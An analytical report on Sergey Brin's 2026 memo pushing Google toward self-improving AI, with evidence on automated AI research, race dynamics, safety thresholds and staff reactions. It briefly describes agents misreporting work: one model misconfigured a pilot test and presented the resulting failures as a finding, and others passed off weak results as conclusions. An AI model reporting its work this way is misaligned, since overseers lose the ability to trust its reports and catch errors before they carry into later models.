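People call this AI takeoff or recursive self-improvement, though they use both terms loosely. In a weak sense, AI already improves itself, because coding agents write much of the software that labs use to build the next model. In the strong sense, which Cai uses, AI improves without human intervention, and no lab has publicly shown anything like that.

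### Brin's own steps and the ones others supplied

Brin's clearest statement on the subject is in the 2025 note, which The Verge published. "AGI will happen with takeoff," he wrote, defining takeoff as the moment when AI improves itself. He expected AI to need a lot of human help at first, "so the most important is our code performance". This reasoning makes sense if researchers' time is a lab's scarcest resource at that stage and coding tools save more of it than any other use of AI. He also wanted the models to work on Google's own code, more than a year before the reports that Google was training models on it.

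The published part of the memo mentions the race and stresses agents, but doesn't link the two. The link comes from The Information's article, which TechRadar quotes as saying that "the end goal is AI takeoff" and that this has been a particular focus of Brin's. In that account, the coding agent works with AI that does maths and runs experiments.

One person familiar with Brin's efforts told Cai that recursive self-improvement was among the areas he steered resources toward. The number of chips or people involved is unknown, and Google declined to answer questions about Brin's recent role.

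Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. Agents can do most of the engineering in AI research.
2. Engineering is the main limit on how fast that research goes.
3. Each better model speeds up work on the next one by enough to keep the process going.
4. The lab that gets there first stays ahead.

Brin ranks code above everything else, which suggests that he accepts both claims about engineering. "Takeoff" more or less means a process that keeps itself going. The claim that the winner stays ahead is an inference from the word "final", since the sprint would not be final if another lab could catch up a year later.

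### How much of the research agents can do

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested agents on a whole research loop. The project was part of an Anthropic fellowship. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had to reduce ten common faults in small open models, such as deception, made-up claims and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong).

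Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, picked a method, wrote the training code and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result on several tests, and the agent tried again. The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a test the agents never saw, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

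For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat them on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the humans. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

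The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans submitted their ideas and couldn't revise them after seeing results. For three of the seven faults, every human idea either failed to score above zero or harmed the model's general abilities, problems that a second attempt might have fixed. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 tries. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top scorer would look about 8 points better than it was. Luck of that size could decide a close comparison, but it can't explain a 65-point difference on deception.

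An earlier Anthropic project had a similar result. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to find ways of training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. A score of 1 means the strong model does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Anthropic reports that nine agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

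Opus 4.8, which did so well for Chen and colleagues, did badly when no program could score its work. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, for their study *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an agent running on Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus chips for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded what the agents wrote.

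The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible directions, much like those the authors had taken, but tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The AI reviewers they consulted never accepted a draft and spotted many of the flaws that the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

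Two papers are a tiny sample. The authors knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness, they found nearly all the same failures.

Epoch AI has tried newer models on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded six models on tasks such as planning research projects and designing graphics, using the standards they apply to employees. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria. In one pilot experiment, Astra allowed the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models.

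A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models in a new group met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at a first attempt. But Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. If the two rounds are comparable, the score of Anthropic's best public model rose 17 points in a few weeks, so anyone who relies on this test to show what AI can't do should expect to revise their conclusions often.

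The premise that agents can do most of the engineering in AI research therefore looks true, and probably already was by the summer of 2026. Practitioners agree. The newsletter Latent Space, which used more than 20 billion tokens of GPT-6 Astra before the model's release in September, counts it among a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the model the automated research intern he had wanted. "Intern" fits the evidence fairly well, since an intern may write excellent code while someone else chooses the problem and checks the work.

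### How much faster research would go

Whether faster engineering makes research much faster depends on how much of the work was engineering. If coding takes a share *f* of research time and becomes *s* times faster, while everything else takes as long as before, the research as a whole speeds up by

*speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)*

If coding is half of the work and becomes ten times faster, the total time falls to 55% of what it was (0.5 + 0.05), and research goes 1.8 times as fast. If coding is 80% of the work, the same speedup cuts the total time to 28%, and research goes 3.6 times as fast.

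| Coding's share of research time | Coding 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

If coding is half of the work, speeding it up a hundredfold instead of tenfold adds little, because after a tenfold speedup coding takes up only 9% of the remaining time. A lab in that position would do better to improve its agents' judgement than their coding.

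The formula may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that researchers keep doing the same things in the same proportions. Kwa's formula, which allows extra code to make up for a shortage of other work, gives a speedup of 3.2 instead of 1.8. Chen's agents show how extra code can do this. An agent that can test 150 methods doesn't have to choose them as carefully as a researcher who can test only three, as long as something scores them reliably.

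Trying more ideas takes more computing power, though. Suppose a project involves five weeks of coding, three weeks of waiting for experiments and two weeks of deciding what to do. If agents cut the coding to half a week, the project takes five and a half weeks instead of ten. The team can then start almost twice as many projects, but those need almost twice as many chip-hours. If the chips were already busy all the time, the experiments queue for longer and the lab produces no more research than before. Google was in something like this position in 2026, when its own AI researchers had to wait for computing power.

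Small experiments get around part of the problem. In the 2025 note, Brin told staff to test many ideas quickly at small scale and warned that working only at large scale leads to minor tweaking. Each training run in Chen's study used a single chip for half an hour, and its methods carried over to models several times larger. But the original models had only about 2 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). A method that works on a model with 30 billion parameters may still fail on the far larger models with which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete, and testing this is expensive.

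Research judgement is the other limit, and it affects how well a lab uses its chips. When an agent chooses the wrong dataset or misconfigures a fifth of its runs, the lab still pays for the computing, and someone has to notice the mistake. Wen and colleagues write that human researchers are the bottleneck in alignment work because there are far more promising directions than people to pursue them. That supports Brin's emphasis on saving researchers' time, but if agents produce many more results, the same few people will also have more to check.

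Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give the most considered version of the case against a rapid takeoff. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take self-improvement seriously enough to build tests for it. But they object that most such tests measure tasks whose results are easy to verify, and they see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. All three worked on the test with the two rejected papers, so it isn't independent support for their view. Epoch AI's results are independent, and they also show models doing better on well-defined tasks than on ones that take judgement.

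The chasm may matter less if people can turn open-ended problems into measurable ones. Chen and colleagues interpret their results this way, with people choosing or building the tests, agents searching for methods, and people refining what the agents find. Yet when their agents optimised for only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to others. People did the part of the research that involved choosing the right set of tests.

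The claim that engineering is the main limit on AI research is at best half right in late 2026. It was probably more accurate in February 2025, when Brin prioritized code. Every improvement in coding agents since then has made the other limits relatively more important.

### Whether the process would keep itself going

A takeoff, in which AI progress keeps accelerating, requires more than a one-off speedup. Research gets harder because the easy improvements tend to be found first, so each better model has to speed up research by more than enough to offset the added difficulty.

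Suppose a lab takes 12 months to build a model. If each new model makes the lab's research 1.5 times as fast, but the next equal step forward takes 1.3 times as much work, the following models take less and less time. If the two numbers are the other way round, each model takes longer than the last:

| Effect of each new model | First model | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research 1.5 times as fast, next step 1.3 times as hard | 12 months | 10.4 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
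| Research 1.3 times as fast, next step 1.5 times as hard | 12 months | 13.8 | 16.0 | 18.4 |
| No help from AI, next step 1.5 times as hard | 12 months | 18.0 | 27.0 | 40.5 |

AI helps a lot in the middle row, where the fourth model takes less than half as long to build as in the bottom row. Progress in the middle row is still slowing down, although someone working at a lab in that position would see agents doing more of the work every year and could easily believe a takeoff was under way.

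Economists express the same comparison as the returns to research effort, often written *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. If AI does all the research, more efficient software also means more research effort, so each doubling takes less time than the last if *r* is above 1 and more time if it is below 1. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated *r* for several kinds of software, including chess engines and computer vision, and got values above and below 1 with wide uncertainty. Those estimates come from human research on other kinds of software, so they are a weak guide to what AI agents would achieve on language models.

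If coding is half of the work and AI helps with nothing else, research can never go more than twice as fast as it originally did. The top row of the table assumes that every model makes research another 1.5 times faster, but two such gains would exceed that limit, making it 2.25 times as fast. A takeoff therefore requires AI to take over the experiments and the judgement as well. The Information's account adds maths and experiments to the coding agent, which makes the argument more plausible than a claim about code alone.

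AI now has the mathematical skill it was missing. Latent Space reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest version of the FrontierMath benchmark. Linford (2026) reports in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that in November a research system using an unreleased Anthropic model proved a quantum computing conjecture from 2008. Of the three skills, AI is still weakest at choosing and interpreting experiments.

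There are early signs of models helping to build models. OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page document on the model's abilities and safety doesn't mention this.

METR judged in the autumn of 2026 that Anthropic's pace of development had doubled, Linford reports. Most of the evidence for that estimate is redacted, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the doubling METR could trace to AI and how much to additional staff and chips. Even if it all came from AI, which would be an enormous advantage over a lab without it, a doubling roughly matches the figure in the table for coding when coding is half of the work and comes to take almost no time. A second doubling would be much better evidence of a self-sustaining process, because faster coding alone couldn't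 easily produce it.

### Whether the first lab would stay ahead

The lead in AI changed hands at least three times in little over a year, which doesn't suggest that leads last. OpenAI was ahead by most general measures after it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Gemini 3 overtook it in November, and by spring Google was behind again. In September 2026, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put OpenAI's new model at the top of Epoch AI's general index with 166, two points above Claude Fable 5.1. By late October, Astra shared first place with Claude Opus 5.5, and Google's best model tied with Fable, according to Epoch AI.

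The best model at coding has also not been the best at everything. In Lee's comparison, Fable 5.1 led Astra in software engineering by 167 to 164, but Astra led overall. In late November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark whose subjects include recursive self-improvement, but called it bad at software engineering. If a lead in coding quickly became a lead in everything else, Anthropic should have been harder to overtake.

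Someone who agrees with Brin has two good replies. The first is that public rankings leave out the models labs keep to themselves, such as the one behind the quantum proof. A lab in the middle of a takeoff would probably use its best model for its own research long before selling access to it, so competitors might not see its lead until it was large.

The other reply is that leads used to be short because no lab's models did much to build the next ones. If two labs are three months apart and their models double in ability every year, the leader's model is about 19% better. If reaching a certain level of ability doubles a lab's pace of research, the leader gets there first and moves twice as fast as its rival for three months. By the time the rival reaches that level, the leader's model is 41% better, although the rival is still only three months behind. If each further advance speeds up research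 again, the gap in ability keeps widening.

That example assumes the follower learns nothing from the leader. In practice, researchers change employers, customers can study a released model's behaviour, and knowing that something is possible makes it easier to repeat. Google is also unusually well placed to benefit from a lead at Anthropic, because it owns a large share of the company and rents it chips. A permanent lead would probably require a very fast takeoff or a leader that hid most of its work.

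Kapoor and colleagues would also question how much the winner would gain. They argue that human and organisational change, more than AI's abilities, will determine how fast AI transforms society. Their example is medicine, where AI may find drugs faster but clinical trials still take years. If they are right, a lab six months ahead in research might spend those months waiting for hospitals, regulators and customers while its rivals catch up. This is a reason to doubt that any one sprint will be the final one, but it doesn't refute the claim that AI will speed up AI research, since a lab doesn't need anyone's approval to use its own agents.

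### The danger of racing

Other critics think Brin may be right about where coding agents lead, and object to the race for that reason. TechCrunch reported that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 and warned against self-improving AI. *Big AI to humanity* (Butterick, 2026) mentions that resignation alongside newspaper opinion pieces calling for somebody to act. Butterick, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs suing AI companies, finds the popular scenarios of rogue AI unhelpful for policy. But he too considers a catastrophe from failed alignment, meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what people intend, much more likely than one from a malicious machine.

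The worry is that when an AI does research whose quality people can't easily judge, its mistakes can pass unnoticed into the next model. That model then does more of the next round of research, and people understand less of it. A race makes this worse, because the obvious way to go faster is to check less. Chen and colleagues cite work by Bowkis and others on these unnoticed errors as one reason for testing their agents only on faults that a benchmark can measure.

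Astra's pilot experiment at Epoch AI is a harmless example. People read the report closely and saw that the supposed finding came from a setup error. In a lab where agents produce a thousand such reports a week, other agents would have to do most of the reading. The rejected conference papers suggest that AI reviewers would catch many of the errors, but that agents may not fix them even when told.

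Supporters of the race usually answer that a careful lab should reach self-improving AI before a careless one. They can also point to Chen's study, which shows that agents speed up safety research at $4 an hour. Both points have some force, but every lab can regard itself as the careful one, so the first gives all of them a reason to hurry. And agents are so far best at fixing faults that people already know how to measure, while the warnings are mostly about faults that people can't yet measure.

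Google DeepMind's own safety rules treat AI that speeds up AI research as a possible danger. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework sets two thresholds for such AI. A model crosses the acceleration threshold if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It crosses the automation threshold if it can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same cost. The framework addresses the risk that someone might steal or misuse such a model, and the risk that the model might act against its developers' intentions while helping to build its successors.

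A model that crosses either threshold isn't banned, but it needs stronger protection against theft. Google DeepMind must also make a detailed case that the remaining risk is manageable, both before releasing the model to the public and for large-scale use inside the company. The rule on internal use matters a great deal for Brin's plan, because a model trained on Google's private code would never be released publicly and so would otherwise not be reviewed, however many of the company's engineers used it.

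The acceleration threshold doesn't define "substantially". The framework's previous version, from February 2025, gave the example of doubling the 2020 to 2024 pace, which is about the size of the change METR reported at Anthropic. If Brin's push produced the same result at Google, the company would have good reason to apply its own review. The review would come when he most wanted his engineers to move fast, and Google itself would decide whether the safety case was good enough.

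## How Google employees and outside observers reacted

No Google employee seems to have responded publicly to the text of Brin's memo, by name or anonymously. Staff often talked to journalists in 2026 about the problems behind it, such as slow adoption of agents, a weak coding model and long hours. Those comments are easy to mistake for reactions to the memo.

Some employees did react to the 2025 note, telling the journalist who published it that it was odd for Brin to recommend 12-hour days after retiring in 2019, just before the AI boom. But that note was published in full, and in it Brin told people when to be in the office. Only two sentences of the 2026 memo have been published, and the one concrete demand in them applied only to Gemini's engineers.

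Fear of getting into trouble for commenting on a leaked message may explain some of the silence, but it can't explain all of it. More than 580 Google employees, including senior Google DeepMind researchers, signed an open letter against the company's April deal with the Pentagon, according to Nolan. Employees were willing to criticise management in writing when they cared enough, and they probably didn't care that much about a demand to use coding agents.

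The Next Web reported that Brin's push met resistance from engineers who wanted people to keep writing important code. This is the nearest thing to a staff reaction, but the engineers were resisting a policy, and it's unclear whether they had read the memo.

### Yegge, Osmani and Hassabis

The public argument about how much Google's engineers use AI began on 13 April 2026, a week before The Information reported the memo, when Steve Yegge posted on X about a conversation with a friend who had been a technical director at Google for about 20 years. Yegge had spent about 13 years at Google himself and was well known for criticising it, partly because one of his internal memos had accidentally become public in 2011. In the post, which Willison reproduces, he compared Google's use of AI to that of the tractor maker John Deere. He wrote that Google had the industry's usual split, with 20% of engineers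 using agents heavily, 20% refusing to use AI and 60% using chat tools.

Yegge blamed an industry-wide hiring freeze. He said hardly anyone had changed jobs for 18 months, so nobody was arriving from outside to tell Google how far behind it was. This explanation is weaker than his observation that Google was behind, because Google had hired a group of coding specialists from Windsurf the year before.

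By the next day the post had 1.9 million views, according to VentureBeat's *Google leaders including Demis Hassabis push back on claim of uneven AI*. Hassabis replied that the friend should "do some actual work" and called the post "completely false and just pure clickbait". Addy Osmani, a director at Google Cloud AI, answered that over 40,000 engineers used agentic coding every week. Jaana Dogan, the engineer who objected to counting tokens, wrote that everyone she worked with used Antigravity "like every second of the day". Paige Bailey, an engineering lead at Google DeepMind, said teams there had agents "running 24/7".

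Yegge told Hassabis that he wasn't trying to misrepresent anyone, but that Google still didn't seem to be doing well by his standard. Yegge's standard was how many tokens engineers used and whether agents had replaced their older ways of working. He offered to retract the criticism if Google could show that its engineers had reached that level. Google doesn't appear to have taken up the offer.

On 20 April, the day The Information published its article, Yegge posted again to say that other Googlers had backed him up anonymously. He said they were afraid of being exposed and worried that people were bullying him.

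Both sides' figures can be true, depending on how many software engineers Google has, which neither man said. Suppose the friend's split is exactly right, every heavy user runs an agent each week and the refusers never do. The rest of Osmani's 40,000 must then come from the people who mainly use chat tools:

| Software engineers at Google | Heavy agent users (20%) | Chat-tool users (60%) | Chat-tool users who must also run an agent weekly |
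|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 (100%) |
| 60,000 | 12,000 | 36,000 | 28,000 (78%) |
| 80,000 | 16,000 | 48,000 | 24,000 (50%) |
| 100,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 | 20,000 (33%) |

If Google has fewer than 50,000 engineers, the two claims contradict each other, because fewer than 40,000 would be left after subtracting the refusers. If it has 60,000, both claims can be true, but the friend's description is misleading because most of the engineers he calls chat users would also be running agents. If it has 100,000, Osmani's figure is misleading because most engineers wouldn't be using an agent in a typical week.

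The categories also overlap. Yegge's example of a chat tool was Cursor, a code editor that can also run agents. Someone who uses an agent in Cursor to fix a bug on Monday and types everything else by hand could be counted in both Osmani's 40,000 and the friend's 60%.

The anecdotes are even weaker evidence. Osmani, Dogan and Bailey all answered from the side of the company keenest to defend its tools, and two of them worked in AI or developer tools, where heavy users are likely to be concentrated. The people who wrote to Yegge had chosen to contact a critic. Google could easily have some engineers who run agents all day and others who hardly use them, without the two groups ever meeting.

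The memo is modest evidence for Yegge's claim. Brin would have had little reason to write that Gemini's engineers "must be forced" to hand their hard jobs to agents if they had all been doing so already, and those engineers worked in the lab Hassabis ran. But Hassabis was rejecting a claim about the whole company, and Brin may have written that line weeks before the argument started. Hassabis was still rash to call the claim "completely false", because Google's own published figure doesn't rule it out.

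### What staff told journalists

Four news organisations published substantial accounts from inside Google between April and August. None of the accounts is representative of the staff as a whole, and some of the same people may have been interviewed for more than one.

| Account | Date in 2026 | People interviewed | Google's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, in The Star | 21 April | current and former employees and executives, no total given | "tremendous adoption" of its coding tools |
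| Axios | late July | half a dozen current and former Google DeepMind employees | denied that morale was holding back its models |
| Nolan | 10 August | three current employees and one former | agreed that coding had to improve, disputed the criticism of Hassabis |
| Cai | 12 August | seven people who knew about Gemini's development | declined to answer questions about Brin's role and staff concerns |

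Only Bloomberg's account dates from the time of the memo. The two from August came out within a week or so of Hassabis's move from chief executive to chair. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) calls that change the biggest upheaval in AI management since OpenAI briefly ousted Sam Altman in 2023. People upset about a reorganisation are more likely to talk to journalists, so the later accounts are probably gloomier than the average employee was.

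In April, most of the complaints were about how Google worked. Former employees told Bloomberg of a clash between AI researchers, who wanted to move as fast as possible, and senior engineers with exacting standards for code. Both groups had good reasons, given their work. A sloppy script written by a researcher's agent may ruin an experiment and waste an afternoon, while a similar mistake in Gmail's login code would affect a large part of the world. A single rule about AI-written code would be too strict for the researchers or too loose for the engineers.

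Brin's demand avoided the worst of this conflict because it applied only to people who build Gemini. His other aim, making the models primary developers, had no such limit in the published lines. An engineer responsible for Gmail or Search might understandably have found that phrase alarming.

Kathy Korevec, who had left for OpenAI that month, had a different complaint. In a post about Google's overlapping tools, she called the fragmentation "a systems problem" and said it was not one of talent. On this view, urging engineers to work harder or use agents more wouldn't help much, because capable teams would keep building competing versions of the same thing. Logan Kilpatrick, who leads AI Studio and the Gemini API, which lets programmers connect their own software to Gemini, gives a more hopeful account. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Google DeepMind’s Logan Kilpatrick*, he describes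 Antigravity as a single harness that now connects Search, the Gemini app, Google Cloud and AI Studio.

If Kilpatrick is right, Google has fixed much of what Korevec complained about. His job includes promoting these products, so he isn't neutral, and neither was she after joining a competitor. He also expects models to take over most of what a harness does within about a year. That would make Google's tidier set of tools less of an advantage and leave the company more dependent on the quality of Gemini, which Brin complained about in the memo.

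By the summer, staff were talking more about exhaustion. "We're behind," one employee told Axios. A Google DeepMind engineer told Nolan that the workload had long meant 60-hour weeks. The engineer accepted that this was a race and people felt they had to catch up, but said constant crunch time "usually doesn't work that well, and people do burn out".

In 2025, Brin had recommended working sixty hours a week. The engineer didn't attribute the long weeks to him, and the published part of the memo doesn't mention hours. But a team that has already worked this way for a year has little extra time to give when asked for more urgency, so the agents would have to save some.

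The same engineer admired Brin, calling him "incredibly hands-on, working hard on stuff and being involved", but couldn't remember ever seeing Hassabis walk around the Gemini area. A former employee called Hassabis "known but not seen". Alex Turner, a safety researcher who had resigned over Google's military contracts, told Axios under his own name that Hassabis lacked the steady internal presence that Altman and Dario Amodei seemed to have.

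Google replied to Nolan that Hassabis was often in the London office and regularly visited Mountain View. Both accounts can be accurate, because Hassabis had handed Gemini's management to his deputies years earlier, and people working on the model might well have seen little of him, especially in California. He seems to have welcomed Brin's involvement. In February, before the memo became public, he told Fortune it had "been fantastic" to have the founders back at work.

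Much of this testimony comes from one engineer, who described the 60-hour weeks, praised Brin and said Google had "dropped the ball" on coding. The safer reading of Nolan's article is that one of the four employees is tired, blames managers for the lag and respects Brin, and that the other three agreed with parts of this, though readers could take these views as typical of Google DeepMind's staff. All four said that having to catch up for the second time in under five years had hurt morale.

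Staff who didn't work on Gemini had more reason to worry about Brin's priorities. Three of Cai's sources said that people under some senior leaders had unusual freedom to do research not directly connected to training Gemini. When several of those leaders left in August, Google didn't immediately say what would happen to their teams or projects, which made some people anxious. Brin's call for key AI staff to go all in on Gemini is unlikely to have reassured them. The Financial Times, as summarised in OODA Loop's *Google’s AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind’s Hassabis steps aside*, reported that a dozen people familiar with the company saw the August changes as a fundamental reordering of its AI leadership in favour of California.

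Another engineer who spoke to Nolan had seen Google react like this before. The engineer said that when something is badly underperforming, Google's usual solution is "a huge reorg", with computing power and priorities moved around to fix it. The strike team and the August reshuffle both fit that description rather well.

### Why outsiders thought Google was behind

The first outside readings of the memo were news summaries with a sentence or two of opinion. TechRadar considered Gemini "pretty adept" at writing code and took the story as a sign of how much Claude Code had rattled the company. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, read the memo as an effort to change how Google builds its own AI and wrote that it "isn't a product response". That reading is reasonable given the reports about training on private code, but it leaves out Google's commercial concerns. People familiar with the matter told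 Bloomberg that Google's leaders feared falling behind rivals whose coding tools were more popular with businesses. The Rundown AI also said Brin told staff in the memo that the real prize is AI that trains the next AI, but no published quotation from the memo contains that.

People who had worked at Google seem to have been the least surprised that its code, money and computing power weren't enough to give it an advantage in coding. *Laggards* (2026), a blog post written on the day of Yegge's first one by someone who had spent five years working on organisational change at Google, treats Yegge's percentages as what anyone should have expected. The former employee had expected Facebook's shift to mobile phones to be good preparation for how hard that work would be, and concludes "I was so wrong".

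Deepti Srivastava, another former Google executive, thought the market was moving too fast for large companies to deliberate. "Speed is your only moat," she told Bloomberg, meaning the only advantage that keeps competitors away. She now runs an AI startup, so she has an interest in believing this. Google's own record is mixed. It was slow to respond to ChatGPT, and although a large company can evidently catch up, Google did not take the lead until it released Gemini 3 three years later.

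### How much losing at coding would matter

Google's lag looks most serious if Raj Gajwani is right that winning at coding provides the data for the next model. Each month that programmers choose Claude Code would then help Anthropic improve and leave Google with less data for training Gemini.

Nolan also raises a more immediate danger, that a weakness in coding could spread to the consumer and business products where Google is strongest. Coding agents were becoming products for people who don't program. Anthropic built Cowork on the technology behind Claude Code, and customers use it to organise files or draft documents. An agent that can find the right files, change them and check the result is useful in an office as well as a software project.

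Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the testing company Artificial Analysis, didn't think Google's position was so desperate. He told Nolan that winning on models was "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, but that Google could do very well without being at the frontier. Google can earn money from AI through its popular applications, cloud business and chips. Hill-Smith's opinion deserves some weight because his own tests placed Google well behind at the time, and he said so. *Does Google even want to win at AI?*, a podcast discussion from August, calls Search the company's "trust fund" and raises the possibility that Google mostly wants to sell cloud services to Anthropic.

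Hill-Smith and Gajwani can both be right. Alphabet could have an excellent decade with the third-best model, thanks partly to what Anthropic pays it, even though Gemini's engineers would have lost the race Brin told them to win. Their views would conflict only if a lead in coding eventually threatened Search, as it would if people began asking agents to do things for them instead of looking things up. Google would then need a good agent to protect Search, its supposed fallback.

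There was also doubt about whether Google could afford to catch up. By late July, Alphabet was on track to spend $190 billion that year, and its free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, had turned negative. Search revenue had also come in slightly below expectations. Mandeep Singh, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, thought this added to concerns about whether the AI spending would pay off.

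These numbers are a poor measure of what coding agents cost Google. Much of the money goes on data centres, which also serve paying customers, and cloud revenue had grown by 82%. A shortage of chips probably limited Brin's plan more than a shortage of cash, given the queue for computing power that Bloomberg had described in May. Concern about cost may even have helped Google somewhat, because businesses were starting to balk at their AI bills. Axios thought the smaller, cheaper Flash models Google had just released met a clear need, though they weren't among the most advanced.

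### Whether Google had left the race on purpose

Romero offered the most contrarian reading in July in *The Actual Reason Why Google “Fell Out” of the AI Race*, suggesting that Google withdrew from the coding race rather than lost it. He starts by observing that OpenAI and Anthropic both expect coding agents to lead to self-improving AI and have reorganised around that goal. OpenAI, for example, cancelled its "side quests" in March to concentrate on agents and business customers. Anthropic predicted in 2023 that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up".

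Romero reasons that a company that believed this would do almost anything to stay in the race, yet Google was releasing models with mediocre scores. He infers that Hassabis didn't believe it. He thinks Hassabis was betting on world models, which learn to simulate the physical world, and steering Google accordingly. Romero calls this "informed speculation" and warns that there is no official confirmation.

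Turing Post, an AI newsletter, published an angry rebuttal accusing Romero of holding the evidence "upside down". The reporting on Brin mostly supports the rebuttal. Google formed a strike team to improve its coding agents, and Brin told staff to urgently close the gap, which wouldn't have happened if the company had given up on them. One of Cai's sources said Brin was also steering resources toward recursive self-improvement. Cai addresses the rumour of a withdrawal and concludes from seven interviews that Google was still trying to have the best model.

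Romero also overstates Hassabis's control. By 2026 Kavukcuoglu was running Gemini's development with Brin's backing, so Hassabis's scepticism, if he had any, wouldn't have been enough to stop Google competing. A weaker version of the theory is more plausible, in which Google may have fallen behind because it was trying to do several things at once, without anyone deciding to stop competing. Cai reports that under Hassabis the lab pursued a wider range of research than its rivals, and that research needed people and chips that could have gone to coding.

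### AI safety writers

No one who writes mainly about AI safety seems to have published a response to the memo. This is a little surprising, since The Information linked it to AI takeoff, which many of these writers consider the most dangerous stage of AI development. The two published sentences may have looked too much like ordinary corporate urgency to deserve an article. Safety researchers inside Google also had a more pressing concern, the Pentagon deal. Turner argued against it for months before he resigned in June, and he gave the deal as his reason, not the race to build better coding agents.

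Some of Google DeepMind's staff publicly supported slower progress. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes an AI newsletter, reports that about 1,337 people signed a statement asking the US government to help them pace the technology. The signatories included senior people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs. The statement isn't about Brin or Google in particular, and it's unclear how many signatories worked at Google.

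In July, Hassabis published a safety proposal that allows for a coordinated slowdown among the leading labs if the risks become serious enough. Three months earlier, Brin had told Hassabis's staff that they were in a final sprint and had to move faster. A person could consistently hold both positions, because no lab would lose its place if all of them slowed down. Until the labs reach such an agreement, an engineer who agrees with Hassabis about the risks still has to decide how fast to move.

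## Google's coding agents from May to December 2026

Google held its annual developer conference, I/O, on 19 May 2026, a month after news of the memo broke. There it launched Antigravity 2.0, a new version of its platform for coding agents, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a small and fast model. Google's *Gemini 3.5* describes the model as "excelling at complex long-horizon tasks", roughly the ability Brin had found lacking. A larger model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, would follow in June.

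### Gemini 3.5 Flash

By Google's own figures, Flash was clearly better at agentic work than its predecessor. *Gemini 3.5 Pro*, a developer's post about the launch, lists it ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the bigger model from February, by 76.2% to 70.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and by 57.9% to 43% on a test of financial work. Flash also led by 83.6% to 78.2% on MCP Atlas, but Google had reported 69.2% for 3.1 Pro on MCP Atlas in February, so the test or its setup must have changed. For SWE-bench Pro, Google (2026) ran its models in an internal version of the Antigravity harness, so others can't easily check those scores.

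Independent testers were less impressed. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* gives the model 155 on the general capability index, one point below 3.1 Pro and ninth among the 188 models tracked at the time. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* reports that the model topped Artificial Analysis's version of the APEX-Agents test but trailed the leading models on coding. So the model was better at using tools than its predecessor but no smarter overall, and Google was still behind on coding, the work Brin cared about most.

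Customers also disagreed about Flash. A product manager at the design company Figma told Bloomberg that it had hit "a sweet spot of speed and quality", according to The Next Web. Freddy Vega, who runs the education platform Platzi, found it slower and more expensive than the previous Flash and far less capable than competing models, and his team moved to Anthropic.

### The flagship that never came out

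At the conference, Pichai asked the audience to "give us until next month" for Gemini 3.5 Pro. Google said in its announcement that it was already using the model internally, as Search Engine Journal's *Google Delays Gemini 3.5 Pro Over Coding Issues* points out. Google did not release the model in June, and it also missed a second date in mid-July.

Coding was a large part of the problem. In July, Bloomberg reported, citing ten current and former employees, that the model had fallen short of Google's internal goals. Google had changed the training data in late June to improve the model's coding, but one of the ten employees called the results disappointing. Two of Cai's sources also said internal tests showed the model lagging in areas such as coding.

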